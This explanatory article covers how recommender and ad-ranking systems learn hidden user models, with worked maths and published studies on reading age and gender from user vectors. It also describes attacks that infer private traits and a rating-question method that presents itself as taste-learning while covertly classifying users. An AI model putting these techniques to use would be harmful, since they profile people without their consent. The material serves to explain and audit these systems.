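# Latent user models inside recommender and ad-ranking systems

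## What do recommenders and ad rankers do, and what is a latent user model?

A recommender selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular person. An ad ranker predicts how that person will respond to each candidate ad, and the platform uses the predictions to decide which ad to show. Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, X and the large online shops all run such systems.

Engineers build recommenders and ad rankers to predict clicks, viewing time and purchases. People differ in what they click on, so a system that predicts well has to hold some information about those differences, even though it was not built to describe people. Much of that information is stored as long lists of numbers that no person wrote or labelled. The latent user model is what a system has learned about a person and stores in this form, rather than in the labelled fields of a profile.

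### From a billion items to one screen

When someone opens the Explore tab on Instagram, the system chooses what to show them in three stages, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026. Retrieval fetches up to 1,500 photos and videos, some from accounts the person has engaged with and some that resemble posts they have engaged with. Early-stage ranking uses a quick calculation to estimate how well each one matches the person and keeps the best 100. Late-stage ranking runs a larger neural network over those 100, estimates how likely the person is to like or save each one, and puts them in order for the screen.

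The funnel is needed because there isn't time to score every item in detail. At one microsecond per item, scoring a billion items one after another would take about 17 minutes, and an app has a fraction of a second. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, describes a shopping recommender that goes from a catalogue of about a billion items to thousands, then to hundreds, then to a final ordering, within a few hundred milliseconds. Ad systems work the same way, and the first stage of Meta's cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand (Meta, 2024). Early stages have time for only a crude comparison, while the last stage can process the person and the item together in detail.

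The system's design determines where information about the person is held. In a conventional pipeline, each stage has its own model, and each model processes the person's history separately. The ByteDance system encodes the history once and uses the result in all three stages. A rival design, OneRec, replaces the stages with a single model that generates the recommended items. The latent user model may therefore be spread across several networks or concentrated in one, and the ByteDance team's commercial result (a 9.74% rise in the value of goods sold) gives other companies a reason to concentrate it.

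X, formerly Twitter, has published the most explicit account of the scoring step. In the documentation that accompanied its code in May 2026, X describes a feed that mixes posts from accounts the person follows with posts retrieved from the whole platform. Filters remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen and posts by blocked authors. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then estimates the probability of fifteen different actions for each remaining post. The list includes liking, replying, reposting and lingering, and also muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

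score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Weights are positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones. With made-up weights of 1 for a like and −50 for a report, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a report would score 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. The transformer scores each post independently of the other candidates, so each set of probabilities is for one person and one post. A later step lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts.

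### What counts as engagement

Such a system also learns from the actions in X's list. The platform logs what it showed and what the person did next, then uses the log as training data. The industry calls this recorded behaviour engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, defines engagement as an action a user takes on an item, including continuous measures such as watch time. It distinguishes engagement from survey answers ("is this item worth your time?"), controls such as muting a term, and quality scores, which are the same for every user. In practice the boundary is loose. Muting an author is a control by the paper's definition, but X predicts it alongside likes.

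Much of the record requires no deliberate act, since a person can add to it just by slowing down while scrolling. On Explore, Meta predicts whether a person will watch more than 95% of a video, or less than three seconds of a reel, and it uses signals such as how often the person has played reels with the sound on. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists the inputs used for recommended posts on Facebook, including how many seconds the person viewed each post (by topic), which posts the person screenshotted in the past 180 days, and which accounts' posts the person shared on WhatsApp.

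Cunningham and colleagues report that most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, and there is a good commercial reason to do so. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed instead, and over the next three months the time those users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Engagement prediction doesn't account for the whole difference, because the ordinary feed has many other ingredients. Platforms also use other signals. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, and some companies train models to predict how people they didn't survey would answer. At one platform those predictions correlated only weakly with the real answers, at about 0.2.

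The choice of signal affects what a system learns about people, because the system learns only what helps it predict the behaviour in its log. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back. Information about which people abandon a video after its title has drawn them in is much more useful for predicting watch time than for predicting clicks alone.

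### The ad auction

Ads add money to the prediction. Each time a slot opens, the platform holds an automatic auction among the ads that could fill it. Kocher and Arun, in *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings*, a 2026 paper by two eBay researchers, give the standard score for an ad whose advertiser pays per click:

expected revenue = P(click, if shown) × bid

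In an invented example, a mortgage broker bids $2.00 per click and a shoe shop bids $0.80. The ad ranker predicts that one person has a 1% chance of clicking the mortgage ad and a 4% chance of clicking the shoe ad. Showing the mortgage ad is worth 2.0 cents to the platform and showing the shoe ad is worth 3.2 cents, so the shoe shop wins with less than half the broker's bid. For another person, the predicted chance is 1% for both ads, so the shoe ad is worth only 0.8 cents and the broker wins. The bids are the same in both auctions, and the winner changes because the predictions about the two people differ.

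Instagram tells its users that Meta's auction calculates a "total value score" from the bid, the estimated rate at which the person will take the action the advertiser wants, and a quality score that reflects, among other things, how often people hide the ad. Before the auction, the advertiser chooses an audience by criteria such as age, location and interests, or uploads a list of its own customers. The auction then determines who in that audience sees the ad. So even if an advertiser targets every adult in a country, the ad ranker's predictions can still determine which of them see it.

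Errors in those predictions cost money. If the true chance of a click on the shoe ad is 1% and the ranker puts it at 4%, the platform gets 0.8 cents for a slot worth 2.0 cents. This is the main reason companies keep enlarging these models. Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) is a very large network that passes what it learns to hundreds of smaller ad models. Meta credits it with raising ad conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's feed in a single quarter. Meta (2026) has since announced ad models as large as language models that run live, and says their purpose is a deeper "understanding" of people's interests and intent. The conversion figures show better prediction, but people disagree about whether better prediction amounts to a model of a human being.

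### Vectors, dot products, loss and training

A vector is a list of numbers. Many recommenders represent each person by one vector, called the user vector or user embedding, and each item by another of the same length. The small demonstration model that X released uses 256 numbers per vector.

The dot product turns two vectors into a single number by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the results. If a person has the vector (0.9, −0.2) and a cooking video has (0.8, 0.5), their dot product is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. For a football video with the vector (−0.5, 0.9), it is −0.45 − 0.18 = −0.63, so the cooking video is the better match. X retrieves posts from the wider platform by finding those whose vectors have the largest dot product with the person's. In matrix factorisation, an older technique, the dot product is itself the predicted preference. *Improving Recommendation Fairness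 without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) writes this as uᵀv, where u is the user's vector and v is the item's.

The calculation is fast because the system can compute the item vectors in advance, but it is crude. *GRank* (2025), a paper on large-scale retrieval, points out that a fixed user vector is the same for every candidate, although people's interests vary with context. The later ranking stages process the candidate and the person's history together in a network. There, the information about the person is partly in the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. These are different from the short list of weights in X's scoring formula.

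Training sets the values of the numbers by reducing a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction was. A common loss for clicks is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. If the system predicts a 4% chance of a click and the person clicks, the loss is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2. If the person scrolls past, it is −ln 0.96, or about 0.04. After each batch of logged cases, the training procedure adjusts every relevant number slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and it repeats this over an enormous number of cases. The loss contains no term for age, personality or mood, but training will tend to produce a number that correlates with age if such a number makes clicks easier to predict.

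### Profile, classifier, latent model

Public argument about what platforms "know" often runs together three different things, and age is a convenient example for separating them.

When people open a YouTube account, they give a date of birth, which is stored in a profile field. The field has a name and a value, and a person or a regulator can ask to see it.

YouTube also uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a user is over or under 18, regardless of the birthdate in the account, in countries that include the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Brazil. According to YouTube's *Kids & Teens* page, the model's inputs include the videos a person searches for, the categories they have watched and the age of the account. If the model classifies a user as under 18, YouTube turns off personalised ads and limits repeated recommendations of some kinds of content. Adults whom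 the model has misjudged can show a credit card or a government ID to prove their age. The model is an explicit classifier, meaning that people built it to estimate a trait they had chosen, and it produces a labelled answer that people can check and contest.

The third thing is what the ranking model learns without being trained to. If teenagers and adults watch different videos, a recommender trained only to predict watch time may still place them in different regions of its vector space. It has no field named "age" that anyone could look up or correct. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) uses the established term "overlearning" for models that encode more than their training objective required, and cites earlier work in which recommenders' user vectors leaked private attributes.

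More of the interesting material now falls into this third class. X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its feed. Engineers used to write rules that an outsider could read in the code. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, an analysis from a German media research institute, notes that earlier releases contained visible measurements for Elon Musk's posts and for Republican versus Democratic posts. Any preferences the current system has are inside the trained model, so reading the code will not reveal them.

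The three also feed into one another, which makes research harder. Instagram's interest categories look like profile fields, but the platform infers some of them from behaviour. GEM takes in activity history and also attributes such as age and location. A researcher who finds age in a user vector therefore has to establish whether age was an input. If it wasn't, the system inferred it from behaviour, and deleting the date of birth from the profile would not remove it from the vector.

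A latent user model raises two questions that profiles and classifiers mostly do not. The first is what it contains. Nobody specified the contents, so the company that runs the system may not know them. The usual way to find out is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a trait from the vectors. The second question is how using this information could raise whatever quantity training rewards. Finding a trait in the vectors does not answer that. The vectors might separate anxious people from calm ones while the ranking makes little use of the difference. The ranking might instead use it to find each person the videos that person already prefers. If training rewards behaviour over months and not just the next click, the most rewarded use might be to show people things that change what they prefer.

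## How does training to predict clicks produce a vector for each person?

Matrix factorisation, an older technique, is simple enough to follow by hand. The matrix is a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, and each entry records what that person did with that item. Most entries are blank because each person sees only a small fraction of a large catalogue. The method gives each person and each item a vector, and predicts a missing entry by taking the dot product of the two vectors. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe vectors of 20 to 100 numbers. They had helped produce winning entries in Netflix's public contest to predict film ratings, where most of the top teams used some form of the technique.

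For a star rating, the dot product can serve as the prediction directly. A click is a yes or a no, so the system needs a probability, and it gets one by putting the dot product through the sigmoid function:

P(click) = σ(u · v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u · v))

Here u is the person's vector and v is the item's. The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A dot product of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88%, and −2 becomes 12%.

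### One click, step by step

Before training, the vectors are random numbers and the predictions are useless. For the logarithmic loss, calculus gives a short rule for how each logged case changes them, which Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, use together with a penalty on long vectors. Without the penalty, the rule is:

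new u = u + step size × (outcome − prediction) × v

The outcome is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Suppose a person has the vector (0.2, 0.1) and an item has the vector (1, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, which the sigmoid converts to a predicted click probability of 0.562. The person clicks, so the error is 1 − 0.562 = 0.438. If the step size is 0.5 and the item's vector is held fixed, the person's vector changes by 0.5 × 0.438 × (1, 0.5), or about (0.219, 0.109). The new vector is (0.419, 0.209). For the same item, the dot product would now be 0.524 and the predicted click probability 0.628.

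If the person had scrolled past, the error would have been −0.562, the vector would have moved to (−0.081, −0.041), and the prediction would have dropped to 0.475.

A click moves the person's vector in the direction of the item's vector, a non-click moves it the opposite way, and the size of the move depends on how wrong the prediction was. This calculation doesn't depend on what the item is about or who the person is. In full training, the item's vector also changes by the same rule, with the roles of the two vectors swapped.

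Some people click on nearly everything, and some videos are popular with nearly everyone. Koren and colleagues attribute much of the variation in ratings to tendencies like these. They account for these tendencies with one extra number for each person and each item, so the vectors represent only the match between person and item.

Non-clicks are harder to handle than clicks. A feed's log shows which posts a person scrolled past, but many research datasets contain only the positive cases. Rendle and colleagues draw items at random and treat them as non-clicks, although the person may never have seen them.

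### Why people with similar clicks end up close together

Suppose a second person starts at (−0.2, −0.1) and clicks the same item. The predicted click probability for this person was only 0.438, so the error is larger than it was for the first person, and the update moves the vector further, to (0.081, 0.041). The two people's vectors were 0.45 apart before the clicks and are 0.38 apart afterwards. If a third person starts at the same point as the first but scrolls past the item, the first and third people's vectors are 0.56 apart after one step.

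If the item vectors stay fixed and training includes a small penalty on long vectors, exactly one vector fits a given person's record best. Over many training steps, two people with identical records therefore end up with identical vectors, wherever those vectors started, and people with nearly identical records end up with vectors that are close together.

Two people can have similar vectors without having clicked any of the same items. If many people click both a sourdough video and a pasta video, training pulls the vectors of those two videos together, even without any description of their content. Training then pushes the vector of someone who has clicked only the sourdough video in nearly the same direction as the vector of someone who has clicked only the pasta video.

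Rendle and colleagues report a test of how much these vectors help prediction. For each person, they hid one item that the person had interacted with, mixed it with 100 random items, and checked whether the recommender ranked the hidden item in its top ten. Guessing would succeed about 10% of the time. On a dataset of film ratings, ranking by popularity alone, which ignores who the person is, succeeded 45% of the time, and matrix factorisation 73%. On data from Pinterest, an app for saving and browsing images, the figures were 27% and 89%. So on Pinterest, most of the improvement over guessing came from information about the person.

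The engineers decide how many numbers each vector has, but not what the numbers stand for, as the textbook chapter *Recommender Systems* (2023) points out. *BPR* (2012), a paper on learning rankings from clicks and purchases, describes the learned numbers as variables for a person's "non-observed taste". In general, a single coordinate doesn't have a meaning, because rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves every dot product, and so every prediction, unchanged. A direction in the space can have a meaning, though, and it may combine many coordinates.

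Koren and colleagues found that the strongest direction in the Netflix data ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films aimed at a male or adolescent audience, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, to dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The training data were star ratings, so this was the most useful single distinction for predicting ratings, and it looks a lot like gender and age. But they based this interpretation on a plot of films and did not check it against the raters' gender or age.

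### Vectors computed from recent actions

A stored vector reflects only what the person did before the last round of training, and the loss that produced it ignores the order of those actions. *BERT4Rec* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why order matters with the example of someone who buys extra controllers soon after buying a Nintendo Switch, but would not normally buy console accessories.

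*Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced SASRec, a model that stores vectors for items but not for people. For each recommendation, it computes the person's vector from their recent actions. It first looks up the vector of each item in the history and adds a second vector that marks the item's position in the sequence. An attention layer then computes a weight for each action and takes a weighted average of the vectors. A small network processes the result, and the model can repeat these two steps several times. The output at the last position is the user vector, and the model ranks candidate items by the dot product of their vectors with it. During training, the model learns to predict the next item at every point in every history.

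A simplified example shows how quickly such a vector can change. Suppose a person has watched two cooking videos with the vectors (0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.3), and the attention weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The blend is (0.68, 0.38). The person then watches a football video with the vector (−0.5, 0.9), and the attention weights become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The blend is now (0.09, 0.64). That single view raises the score for another football video, at (−0.4, 0.8), from 0.03 to 0.48 without changing the network's learned weights.

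Kang and McAuley also tried adding a stored vector for each person back into the model, but predictions did not improve. They write that this is presumably because the model already takes all of the person's actions into account. A company running the model without this addition could delete every user vector and recompute them all from each person's log of actions. The lasting parts of the latent user model are therefore those logs and the network's weights, which everyone shares.

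Sun and colleagues, at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, trained a similar network, BERT4Rec, to fill in random items hidden in the middle of a history, using the items before and after them. To make a recommendation, BERT4Rec adds a blank at the end of the history and fills it in. The original paper reported better results than SASRec, but *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) found that later comparisons disagreed, and that BERT4Rec reached its reputed accuracy only after enough training. The two models are more alike than different in what they learn about people, because both turn a history into a vector, and training shapes that vector by how well it predicts an item.

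### Meta's ad models

In 2024 Meta described moving its ad rankers to this approach. The older models relied on thousands of inputs that engineers had designed by hand, such as the ads a person had clicked in the last N days, or the Facebook pages they had visited with a count for each. Those summaries lose the order of events and include only the patterns somebody thought to look for. The newer models take in the events themselves, each with a timestamp and details such as the ad's category, and learn a vector for each event. According to Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), the company's models progressed from simpler vector-based networks to sequence models of this kind, then to GEM, its large ad model, and then to the Adaptive Ranking Model.

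Meta explained in November 2025 that GEM's training data cover both ads and ordinary posts, so how a person interacts with holiday photos can affect which ads they see. Meta calls the person's activity history a sequence input, and calls age, location and facts about the ad, such as its format and creative content, non-sequence inputs. Separate attention mechanisms process the two groups and other layers combine them, so the model can learn, for example, that a certain click history matters more at one age than at another.

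Meta says that by August 2026 its GEM model had trillions of "sparse" parameters and billions of "dense" ones. The sparse parameters are lookup tables of vectors for items such as ads and pages, and each prediction uses only a few rows of them. The dense parameters are the network that processes those rows. A person's history can have anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of entries. Meta trains the model on several thousand graphics processors.

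Meta uses GEM to train the smaller models that choose the ads, some directly and some through intermediate models for particular areas. One method is distillation, in which the smaller model learns to reproduce GEM's predictions. A predicted click chance of 3.1% provides more information to the smaller model than the fact that this person didn't click. GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time a smaller model trains on them, so Meta adds a small component that corrects them using recent outcomes. GEM also supplies vectors that the smaller models use as inputs, and some smaller models reuse pieces of its network. Although Meta doesn't discuss it, a smaller model with no age field could therefore still learn GEM's age-related predictions if it has enough behavioural data to infer who they apply to.

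Even the smaller models can now be very large. The Adaptive Ranking Model, which has chosen ads on Instagram since late 2025, can have about a trillion parameters. Meta keeps the computation manageable by processing the person's history once per request and sharing the result across all candidate ads.

*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of Meta's ad system that produces a vector for each person. A large "upstream" model processes thousands of past events and other information about the person, but no information about any ad. It compresses this into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which Meta stores. The system usually updates the vector after a new purchase or other conversion, rather than on every visit. When the person opens Facebook, a lighter model combines the stored vector with up to about 400 recent events of each type and with the candidate ad. The upstream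 model uses more than 45 times as much computation on the history as the lighter one does. Meta has since described this two-stage design as a core part of GEM.

So Meta uses both kinds of vector. The stored one describes the person over a long period and can be weeks old if they haven't bought anything, while the light model captures what they did a minute ago. In live tests, the combination raised conversions on Facebook's feed and short videos by 4.3%, an increase Xiong and colleagues value at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

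Their experiments also give some idea of what the model uses. When the input was limited to 1,000 events, an even mix of ad views and conversions gave the best predictions. Conversions alone did worse because they are rare, so the input had to include old ones that might no longer reflect what the person wanted. Views alone did worst. Making the network deeper helped very little when it had only ID numbers for the ads, and much more when it also had vectors describing their content, some of them from Meta's language model LLaMA. Although no engineer had asked for a model of daily routines, the attention weights spiked at 24-hour intervals, so events from the same time of day on earlier days counted for more. The researchers take this to mean that people tend to have recurring interests at similar times of day.

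### Other systems, and what goes in as an input

Other companies have built similar systems. *PinFM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with more than 20 billion parameters that Pinterest first trains on people's general activity and then adapts to particular uses. *TransAct V2* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Pinterest uses to rank its home feed, which takes in very long histories and trains partly on predicting the person's next action. Netflix also has a shared model, which Yesu Feng of Netflix described in a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, a conference organiser. Feng said that the model's basic unit is an interaction event, much as a word is for a language model, and that many applications use the resulting representation of the user. All of this is one-step training, which scores a prediction about a response and does not reward the sum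 of responses over months.

Other papers also report demographic inputs like GEM's age and location. Xiong and colleagues list demographics among the inputs to Meta's ad ranking. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender at the Chinese video app Kuaishou that has a channel for fixed facts. These are the user's ID, age and gender, each represented as a vector of 64 numbers. Other channels take in recent behaviour, 256 videos that the person engaged with strongly, and a compressed lifelong history of 2,000 videos. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a system that picks videos for push notifications. That system also takes in age and gender, and the paper calls such fixed facts a "stabilizer" for the system's model of the person's interests.

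Engineers have a good reason to use age and gender, which provide some information about a new user before there is any behaviour to learn from. In 2009, Koren and colleagues described a method that learns one vector for each attribute, such as an age group or an income level, and adds the relevant ones to the person's own vector. A new user's vector then starts near the average for people with those attributes and moves away from it as clicks come in.

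Finding age in GEM's vectors would therefore not show that the system had inferred it. Location is the only personal input mentioned in Meta's August 2026 post, but the post lists only examples, so it does not show that Meta has dropped age. Strong evidence of inference has to come from systems that receive only behavioural data, or from traits that no company supplies as an input.

### Why training encodes traits that nobody asked for

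Suppose that half the people shown a video are teenagers, and that 6% of the teenagers and 2% of the adults click on it. A system that can't distinguish the two groups can do no better than predict 4% for everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.1679. Predicting 6% for teenagers and 2% for adults lowers the average loss to 0.1625, a reduction of 3.2%. Xiong and colleagues treat a reduction of 0.02%, on a closely related measure, as statistically significant and large enough to affect revenue.

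One video would hardly justify using up a coordinate. But the same coordinate works for every item. Say it is +1 for teenagers and −1 for adults, and each item has a matching number a, which is positive if teenagers like the item more and negative if adults do. Multiplying the two adds a or −a to the dot product, and this raises or lowers the predicted probability in the right direction for each group. When the effects are small, the saving each time the system shows an item is about

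½ × p(1 − p) × a²

where p is the item's overall click rate. The sum of this over every item and every showing is roughly what the coordinate is worth to training. If a trait makes a difference to what people click across much of the catalogue, then a direction that tracks it lowers the loss, whether or not anybody named the trait.

Training can produce a direction that tracks age even if the data has no age column. When teenagers click an item, their vectors move towards the item's vector, and it moves towards theirs. A slight grouping that arises by chance at the start makes the next predictions a little better, so training strengthens it. The resulting direction need not lie along any one coordinate. It tracks age only as far as age shows in behaviour, so a 50-year-old who watches what 16-year-olds watch gets a vector like theirs, which is correct for predicting clicks.

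The experiments with Meta's stored vector partly support this. Because the upstream model has no information about the ad, its 2,048 numbers have to be useful for any ad. Xiong and colleagues found that, for the same extra computation, giving this model a longer history improved predictions less than half as much as giving one to the model that does have the ad. They attribute the difference to compression, which they say keeps only the long-range information relevant to ads of all kinds. Age, income or having children would fit that description well, but the researchers did not test for any of these, and their explanation is an interpretation of the measured difference. *KuaFu* (2026), which describes another large system for compressing histories, lists predicting user attributes among the tasks that a lightweight add-on could perform with the system's shared representation, which suggests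 that its engineers expect the representation to contain such traits.

### When the argument fails

The saving depends on the square of the effect, so weak traits are worth very little. If 4.2% of teenagers and 3.8% of adults click, the difference is a tenth of what it was, and the loss falls by 0.03% where it fell by 3.2% before. Training can also ignore a weak effect completely. Koren and colleagues, like Rendle and colleagues, add a penalty on long vectors so that the system doesn't memorise accidents in the data. In the simplest case there is one person and one item with a single number each, x and y, whose product should match a true effect c. With Koren's squared-error loss, training minimises

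(c − xy)² + λ(x² + y²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best product is c − λ if c is larger than λ, and zero otherwise. With λ at 0.05, the system learns an effect of 0.30 as 0.25, and does not learn an effect of 0.04 at all. Engineers usually choose λ by testing which value predicts unseen cases best, so the threshold tends to be low when data are plentiful.

The system also has limited data about each person. If teenagers and adults click on such videos at rates of 6% and 2%, a system that already knew both rates would typically need a person's responses to roughly 110 to 160 of them to identify the person's age group with odds of 20 to 1. With rates of 4.2% and 3.8%, it would need about 14,000. A trait can therefore have a clear direction in the vector space while most people's positions along it are still mostly noise. For rare traits, the system also has few people from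 whom to learn which items the trait affects.

Finally, the argument can fail when a trait is redundant. Parents of babies click on ads for nappies and pushchairs. Once the vector contains an interest in baby products, a separate direction for being a parent improves predictions only if parents also differ from other people with the same interest. If they don't, nothing in training favours adding one. Kang and McAuley's stored vectors failed to help for a similar reason, since the history already contained the same information. Even without a separate direction, most parents would still be easy to identify from their interest in baby products.

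If the system already has a person's age from their profile, inferring it from their clicks does less to improve click predictions, so the part of the vector learned from behaviour may contain less about age than it otherwise would. If the company then removed the age field and retrained the model, inferring age from behaviour would become more useful again.

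## What do user vectors reveal about age, gender and life circumstances?

If a trait changes what people click on across much of a catalogue, training should leave some trace of it in the user vectors. Researchers look for that trace with a probe. They take a recommender that has finished training, collect the vectors of people whose trait they know from a survey or a profile, and fit a small classifier to most of those people. Then they test the classifier on the rest. A common choice is

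P(trait) = σ(w · u + b)

where u is the person's vector, σ is the sigmoid function, and the researchers choose w and b to fit the known cases. The recommender itself doesn't change. If the probe beats guessing on people it was not fitted to, the vectors contain information about the trait.

The same procedure also works as an attack on privacy. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong et al., 2025) describes an attacker who obtains a recommender's user vectors and knows the gender or political views that some users disclosed. The attacker fits a classifier to those users and applies it to everyone who kept the information private.

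### How to misread a probe

The useful measure of a probe is how far its accuracy exceeds the majority-class rate, which is the share of users in the largest group. If 95% of users are adults, a probe that always predicts "adult" is 95% accurate without learning anything from the vectors. Some papers report only accuracy, which can make a useless probe look impressive.

A good score also doesn't show that the recommender uses the trait, because the researchers chose w and the recommender doesn't use it to rank items. Suppose a system gives women the vector (0.6, 1) and men the vector (0.6, −1), and the second number in every item's vector is zero. A probe would identify gender perfectly, yet every dot product, and so every recommendation, would be the same for both groups. Real cases are less extreme, because the usual penalty on long vectors would shrink such a useless coordinate. But to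 find out how much a readable trait matters, researchers have to change it inside the system and see how much the recommendations change.

### Gender and age in film ratings

Much of the evidence comes from MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. Its "1M" dataset has about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, along with each person's self-reported gender, age band and occupation.

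In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) trained a recommender on this dataset using BPR, a method that learns rankings from what people did and did not watch. The recommender received no demographic data. They then fitted probes for gender and for seven age bands, using user vectors of three sizes. They also hid the last film each person had watched and counted how often the recommender put it in its top ten.

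| Numbers in each vector | Gender correct | Age band correct | Hidden film in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.97% | 41.29% | 3.05% |
| 20 | 77.55% | 44.16% | 3.00% |
| 50 | 77.80% | 44.90% | 2.65% |
| Always guess the largest group | 71.7% | 34.7% | – |

The vectors contain some information about age and gender, but far too little to predict either reliably. With vectors of 50 numbers, the gender probe is about 6 points more accurate than guessing that every user is a man, which removes roughly a fifth of the errors. The age probe gains about 10 points and removes roughly a sixth.

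Increasing the vector size from 10 numbers to 50 made age noticeably easier to read but made the recommendations slightly worse, so how much a probe can read does not depend simply on how well the recommender works. The larger vectors may have stored more of each person's record than was useful for predicting the next film, and the probe could use the extra information.

Resheff and colleagues also offer a proof that a useful recommender must leak relevant traits. The proof is valid, but it requires the predictions to carry more information about the outcome than remains uncertain once the trait is known. In the earlier example, 6% of teenagers and 2% of adults click on a video, and knowing everyone's age group lowered the average loss by only 3.2%. To meet the condition, the system's predictions would have to remove about 97% of the uncertainty about who clicks, and no recommender can do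 that. Their corollary that any meaningful system leaks any user characteristic therefore goes too far, and the measurements are much better evidence of leakage than the proof.

Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues had already predicted gender directly from people's film ratings with about 80% accuracy, a result they cite in *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013). If that figure is comparable with the 77.8% above, a vector of 50 numbers keeps most of what a person's full list of ratings reveals about gender.

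Their 2013 paper describes a more deliberate method. They added a term to matrix factorisation for how differently two groups, such as men and women, rate each item:

rating = u · v + (group's tendency for this item) + noise

A recommender that has learned these tendencies can ask a new user to rate the films on which the groups differ most, while presenting the questions as a way to learn the person's taste. After ten questions, the method classified people 3–20% more accurately than the alternatives Bhagat and colleagues tested, depending on the dataset, without making recommendations worse. An ordinary recommender's vectors contain these traits as a by-product of training, but this result shows how easily a company could infer them deliberately.

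Better inputs to the classifier also help. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, surveyed 630 people about which film genres men and women prefer. They then counted each MovieLens user's films in the stereotypically male and female genres and gave the classifier both counts along with the ratings, which worked better than the ratings alone. With only a few thousand labelled users, a classifier has trouble learning what each film indicates, so general knowledge about genres helps.

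### Finding patterns without labels

A probe can only find traits that someone thought to test for and had labels for. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tried to list what user vectors contain without choosing traits in advance. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, they argue that a user vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few behavioural patterns, such as "dog lover" or "new parent", and that a sparse autoencoder can recover these patterns.

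The derivation starts with a simple case. Give every purchase a vector, and let the user vector be the average over the person's purchases. Assume that each purchase is an independent draw from one of the person's patterns. If a share w₁ of the purchases comes from pattern 1, whose typical purchases have the average vector d₁, and so on, then the expected user vector is

u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

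For example, suppose dog owners' purchases average (0.9, 0.1) and new parents' average (0.2, 0.8). Someone whose shopping is 70% for the dog and 30% for the baby gets a vector near (0.69, 0.31). The equation is little more than a weighted average of the group averages. The substantive assumption is that the same patterns recur across many people and that each person has only a few of them.

A user vector may encode more patterns than it has numbers. If so, the patterns' directions have to overlap, and no single coordinate corresponds to any one pattern. Interpretability researchers call this superposition.

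The result is exact, on average, for vectors made by averaging. For transformers, the networks behind recommenders such as SASRec and BERT4Rec, Kozaczuk and colleagues argue only that it is plausible, because attention makes the contribution of one purchase depend on the others. They rely on a hypothesis from language-model research that networks store features as directions that add together. They also average the network's outputs over all positions in the history, whereas SASRec normally ranks items with the output at the last position. For vectors taken from a single position, they offer only a conjecture.

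### How the sparse autoencoder works

The sparse autoencoder receives a user vector u and computes a longer list of activations, a. It then tries to rebuild the vector from them:

a = ReLU(W₁u + b)

û = W₂a

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the original vector space, and each activation is the amount of that direction in the person's vector. Training minimises

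‖u − û‖² + λ × (sum of the activations)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of directions, so the network learns to describe each person with as few directions as possible. On the shopping data, an average of about 23 of the 512 available directions were active for each person.

The directions come without names, so the researchers gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the records of ten people with high activations on each direction and ten random people with none, and asked it what set the first group apart. One resulting name is "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers". To search for an audience, they describe it in ordinary words, and a second language model scores each named direction's relevance from 0 to 10. The system keeps directions that score at least 5 and ranks people by a weighted sum of their activations on them. The search is "zero-shot", meaning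 it uses no examples of people known to belong to the audience.

### Planted patterns

Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether the autoencoder finds real patterns by building a dataset in which they already knew each customer's traits. They had a language model write 75 shopper types, including "Marathon Runner", "Coffee Connoisseur" and "New Parent". They assigned two to six types to each of 100,000 invented customers and had another model write matching purchase histories, in which 5–20% of the orders were noise. Then they trained SASRec on the histories and applied the autoencoder to its vectors.

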